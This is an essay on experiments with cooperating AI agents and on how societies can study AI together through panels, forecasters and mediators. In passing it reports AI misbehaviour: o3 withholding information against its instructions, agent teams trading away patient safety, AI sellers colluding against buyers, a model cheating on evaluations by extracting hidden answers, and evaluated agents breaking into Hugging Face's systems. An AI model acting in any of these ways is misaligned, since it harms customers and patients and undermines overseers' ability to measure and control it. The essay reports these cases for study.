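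Whether cooperation benefits the agent itself helps explain why more capable models can cooperate more in some games and less in others. In the lake game, an agent that takes less this month can catch more later, so a better understanding of the game favours restraint, whereas in a one-off dilemma it favours defection.

### When helping costs nothing

Cooperation should be easiest when helping is free and everyone has the same goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with ten copies of a model over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the group. Agents could look up who held a piece and ask for it. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

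A simple program completed about 204 tasks by asking for every missing piece, sending every piece on request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. Averaged over five runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent, o3-mini 50 per cent and the stronger o3 only 17 per cent. Among the eight models tested, general ability was almost unrelated to how many tasks they completed.

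To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 completed 95 per cent of the possible tasks, so it knew how to ask for information and use it. When software made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the group completed 15 per cent. The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information even though it gained nothing by doing so, and they found explicit reasoning about withholding it in the agents' private notes.

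The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary version, yet the share of possible tasks it completed fell from 50 to 17 per cent when requests were automated. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain why it did so much worse when others sent more requests. Perhaps it coped badly with the larger number.

Spelling out what to do roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble with the procedure, while a small bonus for each piece sent got models that had been withholding pieces to share them. An owner who mistook the first problem for the second could pay for a bonus that had no effect.

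Agents working for the same employer can also leave a gap that no single agent treats as its job to fill. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task they had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it couldn't do both.

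The teams tended to save money in ways that were worse for patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the gap didn't consistently grow or shrink with capability.

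Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents that had each written one part of the program often didn't test the whole, and some that noticed the danger to patients treated it as outside their job. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most effective fix was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

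### Sanctions, reputation and memory

People in the human version of the common fund used 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all, which kept its earnings high among copies of itself. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this also leaves some doubt about whether the models understand deterrence. A group that only rewards might have little means of stopping a member who keeps taking.

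Tewolde and colleagues also scored each device they tested from 0, if everyone defects, to 100, if everyone cooperates. Groups averaged 7 without any device. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the score to 59, a mediator to 70 and contracts to 80. Letting players see a new partner's record raised it only to 32, and also showing them the records of that partner's earlier partners reduced it to 23.

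In theory, reputation should work as well as the other devices in these games. One difficulty is that a player who refuses to cooperate with a known cheat gets a defection on its own record, and the next partner has to work out why. The models did this badly. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet, and showing them more rounds of history made things worse.

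Longer memory also made one model less cooperative in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which varied how many past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma the models could see. When GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning first, it cooperated 99 per cent of the time if it saw one past round and 25 per cent if it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, however many rounds they saw. Superhuman systems would presumably handle long records better, so this is only weak evidence that reputations would fail among them.

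The experiments provide much less evidence about the order in which agents act, which Bajaj and colleagues consider very important. The agents in GovSim chose their catches at the same time, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues divided scarce electricity in proportion to what each agent requested, and Yadav and colleagues shuffled the order every round. These are sensible ways to keep order from distorting the results, but they also prevent the experiments from measuring its effect. Outside the laboratory, a fast system may regularly reach a shared resource before a slow one.

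### Cooperation at the customers' expense

In the games so far, cooperation has been good for all the players, but cooperation between sellers can be bad for their customers. Suppose two AI systems sell the same product for different owners. Each unit costs 4 to make, and 100 customers each buy one a week if the price is no more than 10. If the sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about 4. If both keep it at 9, each sells to half the customers and makes a profit of 250 a week, and the customers together pay about 500 a week more.

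A seller that lowered its price to 8.90 could take all the customers and earn 490, but only until the other seller responded by cutting its price to 4. So keeping the price at 9 is better for a seller that values next week's profit at least about half as much as this week's. The sellers can do this without messages or a contract, as long as each sees the other's prices and expects a response to any cut.

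Language models can collude without being told to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Fish and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which AI sellers avoided competition or divided markets among themselves. Economists had already raised the same concern about simpler pricing software. Each system may serve its owner well while together they harm buyers. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that mechanisms for cooperation can support collusion. To judge whether a high cooperation score is good, one therefore needs to know who is outside the game and might be harmed.

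In July 2026, many instances of one developer's agents worked together towards a goal that nobody had approved, according to an investigation by the research organisation METR that Großmann cites. The ability to coordinate therefore does not ensure that AI systems will coordinate for the common good.

### From language models to superhuman systems

More capable and better aligned systems would probably avoid some of these failures, such as draining the energy reserve they depended on or withholding free information against their instructions. But defecting is the correct choice for a model told to maximise its own points in a one-off dilemma, and a superhuman system with the same instruction would also defect. The most vivid experimental evidence therefore concerns failures that may not last, and the case that others will persist still rests mainly on the payoffs.

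The wording of a prompt can also change the outcome of a game, even when the players' incentives are effectively the same. Doubling every payoff, for example, shouldn't affect a rational player's choice. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that, across 12,000 pairings in five languages, the scale of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, by amounts that depended on the model and the language. A cooperation rate measured in English with one set of payoffs may therefore not hold for the same model with different payoffs or in another language.

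Another difficulty is that models may already know the game they are playing. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect that this is partly because the models' training data contain so many discussions of it. A model may be repeating what people have written about the game instead of working out what to do. The energy reserve is a better test in this respect, because the agents saw a description of batteries and nightly demand, and nothing that identified it as a standard problem. This matters because governments and companies will rarely face a dilemma with a well-known answer.

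The groups were also small, with two to ten agents, and most of the repeated games lasted only 12 to 24 rounds. Yadav and colleagues report similar results over longer runs, but no one knows whether the results of the other games would hold up too. Longer games can make cooperation easier to sustain, but they also give small mistakes more time to accumulate. In most of the experiments, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. Copies may share blind spots, as all four agents did when they drained the reserve, or find it unusually easy to predict each other. Rival owners with different systems could lose that advantage.

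One also can't simply extend a trend from today's models to future ones. Two of the three models in the energy experiment were small or fast versions, and many of the models in the other experiments are already out of date. Even among recent models the direction isn't clear, since Mythos Preview had opposite results on two tasks. Tests of one model on one task don't show how a team of its successors will behave on a different task.

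A variation on the energy experiment could separate failures caused by short-sightedness from those caused by the collective action problem. The original game rewards patience, so better models should eventually learn to preserve the reserve even if each cares only about itself. Researchers could then add agents until each one bears so little of the damage it causes that even a patient, selfish agent would keep drawing from the reserve. If the better models preserved the reserve in the first game but drained it in the second, greater ability would have fixed their short-sightedness but not the collective action problem.

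## Why would societies have to keep studying AI together for decades?

Short experiments on groups of AI agents can't show how such groups would affect a society over many years. Collective sensemaking is how a society works out together what is happening, what it means and what to do about it. Five reasons, some stronger than others, suggest that this work would have to continue for decades even if AI goes well.

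### Who pays for the knowledge?

Knowledge of AI's effects is a public good, so countries acting alone will produce too little of it. Suppose a study of how AI affects wages costs $10 million and is worth $2 million to each of 20 countries. It is worth $40 million in total, but no country will pay for it alone.

A country that would gain 12 from the study would still pay for it alone, as Olson expected of the larger members of a group. Superhuman systems would help even more if they cut the cost to 1.5, because every country would then do the study for itself. Together they would waste 28.5 on duplicate studies, but they would all have the knowledge.

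But better analysis can't replace missing data. Weyl, Evans and White point out in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that AI developers can see in detail how people's work is changing, while governments have neither the arrangements for sharing this data nor the capacity to analyse it. A company that released the data would bear the cost and might help its competitors, while most of the benefit would go to others.

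OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how much AI agents help the company's researchers, and calls for all AI labs to be required to publish such figures. The requirement would work like the vote in the common fund example, since each company would disclose its figures knowing that the others had to do the same.

Sharing some findings would help rivals build more powerful systems sooner, so more sharing isn't always better. The public-good argument for sharing is strongest for knowledge about AI's effects on things like jobs and health, and weaker for knowledge about what makes AI more capable. The same data can contain both kinds of knowledge.

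### Measurements that wear out

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On 8 May, a little over three months later, it added a notice to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, according to the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

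In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Researchers can't keep adding longer tasks forever. The original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 4,096 hours in 32 months. A person would need about two years of full-time work to complete a task that long and provide a human baseline, and by then the models being tested would be long out of date.

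Another test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the best models scored half a per cent or less when it was new in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this score relied on special supporting software, and that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral software. Within six months, the test had become too easy for one model under favourable conditions, while researchers still disagreed about what the score meant.

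Models can also distort a measurement by cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating attempts.

Different kinds of evidence can also give different pictures. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, which is messier than test tasks. In OpenAI's figures, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. That is rapid progress, but 35 per cent is well below what one might expect from METR's chart.

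Societies need new measurements for as long as AI keeps changing. If progress stopped, researchers could catch up with what the systems can do, though people would keep finding new uses for them. Superhuman systems might eventually design the tests themselves, but when METR asked current models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

### Effects that no single test can show

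Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting one. A developer tests an AI assistant by giving it to five of them, and their chances double to 20 per cent. The other 95 applicants see their chances fall only to about 9.5 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. The trial is a success, so the developer releases the assistant and all 100 applicants buy it. Their chances return to 10 per cent, but they have all paid for the assistant.

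The trial was conducted honestly and measured what it was meant to, but the effect on all the applicants together didn't exist until they were all using the assistant. Effects on wages, culture or the distribution of power can take much longer to appear, and no test before release can run for 20 years. Some effects may also come from many systems at once. An author at RAND, an American research institute, argues that models and agents together already have capabilities that no single model has, and that rules aimed only at the most advanced models will miss the resulting risks.

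People are also bad at guessing which effects to look for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health. Many widely predicted dangers, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised when the guide appeared. A society that relied on early forecasts would have prepared for the wrong problems.

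The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Some invented figures show how reasonable people can get caught in it. A new system might cause harm worth 60. Redesigning it at launch would cost 10, but the harm seems only 10 per cent likely, so the expected loss is 6 and a redesign isn't worthwhile. Ten years later everyone knows about the harm, but a redesign would now cost 90, more than the harm itself, so they put up with it. If someone had kept studying the system, evidence after three years might have raised the probability to 70 per cent, while a redesign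 still cost only 30. The expected loss would have been 42, enough to justify the change.

Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct, since some mistakes are unavoidable. Superhuman systems could help by forecasting harm earlier and rewriting software quickly. They would help less with resistance from people who profit from the existing design. Faster adoption would also shorten the period when there is some evidence and change is still practical.

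### Evidence from the companies under judgement

Much of the research on advanced AI happens inside a few companies, so outsiders depend on them for evidence about it. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff to find out whether AI was speeding up its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

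Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right choice. Both positions are reasonable, because publishing the evidence could help the public judge the danger but could also increase it.

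The companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it uses the model access and computing credits that companies give it.

Outside reviewers can still find faults. In May, METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use whose sample size and questions had weaknesses. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

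Readers can't correct for a developer's interests simply by discounting everything it says. A developer may understate risks to avoid regulation, or try to attract investors by overstating what its models can do, but it may also publish unflattering results. OpenAI, for instance, reported that its agents succeeded on their own in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running its models.

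Governments could weaken this reason more easily than the other four, by giving inspectors full access and requiring them to protect trade secrets. But dependence on the companies could also deepen if inspectors needed those companies' AI systems to understand what they were inspecting.

### What would count as a good result?

Suppose reliable data showed that people with AI companions felt less lonely but spent two fewer hours a week with their friends. Everyone could accept both findings and still disagree about whether these people were better off. More data might show what else had changed, but it wouldn't settle how much an hour with a friend is worth.

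People who had grown up with AI companions might not see the lost hours as a loss. Their approval would be some evidence that the change was good, but weaker evidence if the companions had encouraged it, so they would also have to ask how they came to approve. Nobody today can judge for them whether the change was good, and a decision that is hard to reverse would make it difficult for them to act on their own judgment.

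Disagreements about values call for study as well as politics, because values determine which effects people bother to measure, and findings can change what people want. A government that looked only at income would never learn about the two hours. This reason for studying AI together may well last longest, because it doesn't depend on fast progress in AI or on secretive companies.

### Would only a short period matter?

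The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued in March 2025 that making AI safe is a never-ending task for institutions. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, whether that is producing energy or destroying cities. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions, not technical faults. He would therefore focus on making governments more capable, holding developers to account and preparing for disasters.

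One commenter on Casper's essay thought this made no sense. They argued that if people lose control of systems much more capable than themselves, human institutions will no longer matter. If people keep control, they will have far more intelligence to apply to their problems, and greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. Either way, the commenter thought, the period that matters will last "at most a few decades", during which humanity will hand control to a successor, such as aligned AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence. The successor's institutions will be so different that worrying about the weaknesses of present ones is mostly pointless. Much of the work needed for the handover to go well is technical, and the people of today will have little influence afterwards.

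METR's findings give some support to this objection. If AI has already almost doubled the pace of progress at one company, and METR saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the following 12 months, the decisive period could be short.

Casper replied that the argument seemed to depend on a small regime taking over the world, which he thought unlikely, and that people could easily use such a view to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied this, arguing that smarter systems could solve coordination problems honestly and that institutions would adapt, as they had adapted to the internet and democracy.

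They disagree more about whether the work ever ends than about the next few decades, because even the commenter expects the critical period to last up to a few decades. Superhuman systems could do much of the work, including the research, the bargaining and the inspections, but people would still have to find out which systems they can trust.

Checking predictions about slow effects takes time, however intelligent the systems are. To learn whether a system can predict what a policy will do in 20 years, people have to wait 20 years, even if the system makes a thousand such predictions at once. A good record over one year would be encouraging, but it might be weak evidence that the system can predict effects that take a generation to appear.

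In mathematics, a simple program can check a long proof by a much more capable system. No such check exists for questions of judgement, and current models are weaker at these than at mathematics. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Future systems may be much better, but people would still need some way to know that.

Rivals also have to trust the same findings. Suppose two states agree to stop training larger AI models once a measure of danger reaches 100. One state's AI system estimates the current level at 90, and the other's estimates it at 110. Both systems may be honest, but each state has a reason to prefer the estimate that suits it, and more intelligent systems may only help each state defend its own number. Anthropic and METR could both study the private evidence about Anthropic's models, but they still differed over the early-warning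 threshold. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its assessment had several plausible interpretations. Rival states would need to agree in advance on how to measure the danger, and to revise the method as AI changed.

Even if the states all trusted the same findings, someone would still have to decide what to do about them and whose wishes should count. If the states left this to an AI system, they would first have to agree on its goal, like the ten owners on the river. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that many people now say they don't want to hand the future over to AI. He adds that many also recognise strong pressures to do so, and that refusing is not in itself a plan.

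The objection is strongest if there is a single, irreversible handover. In another post, Casper argues that the acute danger from transformative AI will end only under a regime that has exclusive control of the technology, is benevolent and stable, and succeeds at alignment. A multipolar world has no regime with exclusive control, so if one country hands its decisions to an AI system, the others still have to decide whether to trust that system. Their own AI systems could make this work much faster but wouldn't end it.

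### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, compare it to electricity, and reject the idea of one decisive moment. They say that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

They separate three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion can take a long time even when invention is fast, because firms have to change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Weyl and colleagues similarly describe how industrialisation, electrification and the internet each required decades of investment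 in laws, training and new ways of organising work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is weak evidence about what follows. If AI does 1 per cent of a country's work this year and 2 per cent next year, its share could be growing by one percentage point a year or doubling every year. Six years from now, AI would do 7 per cent of the work in the first case and 64 per cent in the second.

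Evidence so far supports both views. METR's estimate suggests that invention is speeding up, while Naam's comparison suggests that real work changes more slowly than benchmark scores. Both could be right if laboratories are progressing very fast while most workplaces change much more slowly.

If AI is a normal technology, societies need to study it steadily over a long time, largely through statistical offices, regulators and universities. They would have time to notice and correct mistakes. Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. If only a short period matters, most of the work has to be done early, because inspectors need access and rivals need methods they both trust before the most powerful systems arrive. Superhuman systems might take over much of the work later.

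A society that can't tell which view is right has good reason to prepare early. Suppose preparing now takes 10 units of resources, while preparing later takes 6 because there is less to rebuild when the technology changes. If the critical period is short, a society that waited loses 100 units. Preparing now is then better if the chance of a short period is above about 4 per cent.

But spending all the money in the first few years would leave none for studying effects that appear after 20 years. Governments find it hard to keep paying for such work when nothing seems urgent. In 1995, the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies. Weyl and colleagues argue that legislatures must rebuild their ability to assess new technologies.

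## How could people and AI systems reach a shared understanding of AI?

Two international bodies now collect and weigh the research on AI, doing some of what the Office of Technology Assessment once did for Congress. A society also has to judge what may happen next and argue about what it wants. AI systems can help with both if people have good reason to trust them.

### Scientific panels

The *International AI Safety Report* began with a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, as do AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the writers decide what to include. The report makes no policy recommendations. The nominating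 countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, and leaves out subjects from the first edition such as copyright and bias. Because the field changes a lot in a year, the team also publishes shorter updates. The *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management, came out less than three months before the 2026 edition.

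The UN General Assembly created the other body in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva. The next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in May 2027, according to the announcement of the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

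The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. It announced the first on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

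The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates findings from policy in a different way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and remain responsible for the scientific conclusions. A government that has approved a summary can hardly dismiss it later. But a full cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN's AI panel needs no government's approval and took only four months from its first meeting to its first report, but governments may find it easier to ignore findings they never approved.

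The AI panel has other limits. The resolution that created it excludes military uses of AI, so the panel can't give rival states a shared account of an arms race. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel also says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effects on jobs or how well existing governance measures work.

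Ressa told reporters that the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the findings harder to attack but can hide useful information. If 24 members expected a serious harm and 16 didn't, the panel might report only that the evidence was uncertain. Its mandate includes documenting disagreements, so the panel could publish how many members hold each view.

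The two bodies overlap. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN panel are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel cites that report. So when the two agree, for example that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected teams.

### Forecasters and their record

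Forecasters put probabilities on future events, so anyone can later check how well they did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and 80 experts on threats to humanity. The participants spent months exchanging forecasts and arguments. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the discussion had hardly narrowed such gaps.

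Three years later the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. The experts' forecasts about AI were closer, but across all subjects neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who forecast well in the short term didn't agree about the long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore couldn't settle the dispute about extinction. The institute has since set up a panel of experts who regularly answer new questions about AI, and their forecasts should provide more evidence about whose judgement to trust.

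AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap more than 90% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

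In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Winning a contest with hundreds of entrants depends partly on luck, so one win is weaker evidence than the comparison of teams. The Forecasting Research Institute also announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best people.

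Cheap forecasts of this quality would help a small country that can't afford its own team of analysts. But most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve within months, and governments often need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions and found it did significantly worse. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

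Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. For example, the danger from some use of AI might be equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, the chance of an accident is 30 per cent without restrictions and 20 per cent with them. If it is low, the chances are 4 and 2 per cent. Governments can partly see the danger, so they impose restrictions in 80 per cent of the high-danger cases and 20 per cent of the others. Accidents then follow 16.4 per cent of decisions to restrict and 9.2 per cent of decisions not to, because governments mostly restrict the high-danger cases. A hasty reader of these correct figures would conclude that restrictions cause accidents, even though they make accidents less likely whether the danger is high or low. To advise on policy, a forecaster has to estimate the effect of the restrictions themselves, and nobody can check that estimate by waiting, because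 only one of the two policies will happen.

### An AI mediator

Forecasts alone can't settle what people should want. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could help people decide that. The system was named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach legitimate agreement through free and fair discussion.

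People in Britain, working in small groups, each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these rankings in a simulated election to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, the system revised it using their criticisms, and the members voted on the revised version.

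The experiments had 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

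These effects are modest, and the team that measured them also built the system. Participants never spoke to one another, so the experiments don't show whether they came to understand their opponents better or just accepted a well-written compromise. Tessler and colleagues also note that the system doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group believed the same myth about AI, it could write a polished statement that repeats the myth. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* that such systems can help discover where people might agree, but warn against letting the systems make binding decisions.

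This kind of mediator suits disputes about values better than disputes about evidence. People who disagree about how much an hour with a friend is worth might still agree on a rule for AI companions, such as letting companies sell them to adults but not to children. Before the mediation, organisers could give everyone a scientific panel's findings so that the group starts from the same facts.

### Notes that opponents both find helpful

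Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a different method to find agreement. Users write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes. The system shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

To find such notes, the software estimates five quantities from all the ratings and uses them to predict each rating:

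rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Nobody tells the software about anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from who tends to like the same notes.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are in a camp with viewpoint +1 and ten are in a camp with viewpoint −1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and any other as 0. Everyone in the larger camp rates the first note helpful, and nobody in the smaller camp does. In each camp, 80% rate the second note helpful. If we ignore the baseline and differences in leniency, the first note has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller. The second has a helpfulness of 0.8 and no slant, so it ranks higher, even though 80 people rated it helpful and 90 rated the first helpful.

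Published notes seem to be reliable. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination* (2024), Allen and colleagues found that more than 97 per cent of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues estimate that a post gets about 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appears on it, but little more than a tenth fewer over its whole life, because much of the sharing happens before the note arrives. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts when X introduced Community Notes, and they also attribute this to the delay.

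Since 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, but people still rate them. This could shorten the delay. It wouldn't help where the two camps agree on nothing, because no note would appear, or where they share a mistaken belief. Disputes about AI may also not follow the usual political camps, and the software would need many ratings on the subject to identify who disagrees with whom.

### Tools that are still only sketches

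*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of proposals partly by Forethought, describes many more tools of this kind. It suggests improving strategic awareness, or people's grasp of what is going on, through forecasts as easy to get as a web search, scenario planning on demand and automated analysis of public information. Other tools would trace where a claim came from, track how often a speaker has been right, or extend Community Notes to everything people read.

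Proposed coordination tools would quickly find where a group agrees. They would also negotiate for each party through a neutral system that can see confidential information. Two rival states that disagree about how dangerous a model is could use a similar system to publish a single estimate based on both states' secret data.

The series describes these tools as early sketches that will probably differ from the real ones. Forecasting is the most advanced, as the Metaculus results show. The neutral verifier is much further off, because both states would have to trust it as fully as they would a jointly built enforcer.

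Some of the tools would also need protection against gaming. A company that made 95 routine true statements and five false ones about the dangers of its models would be right 95 per cent of the time. A useful reliability score would have to give more weight to the most important claims, and somebody would have to decide which claims those are.

### Ten advisers or one?

Many of these tools would rely on a few AI models, and people might mistake repeated answers for independent confirmation. Suppose a government thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and asks ten judges, each of whom is right 70 per cent of the time. If the judges err independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties. If all ten of these independent judges say the system is safe, the odds that it is are about 4,800 to 1, because each verdict multiplies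 the odds by 7/3.

Now the government asks ten copies of one AI judge, which all give the same answer. The majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, so the odds that a unanimous verdict is correct are 7 to 3, the same as if the government had asked once.

Most groups of advisers fall somewhere in between. If ten otherwise independent judges share a blind spot that makes them all wrong in one case in 100, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right fall from 4,800 to 1 to about 3 to 1. This is because independent judges all get the right answer in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, whereas the blind spot makes them unanimous whenever it applies. If it affects one case in ten, a unanimous verdict is wrong about four times in five, so the government should be more suspicious of complete agreement than of a split vote. The group is still worth consulting, since its majority is right 81 per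 cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a single judge.

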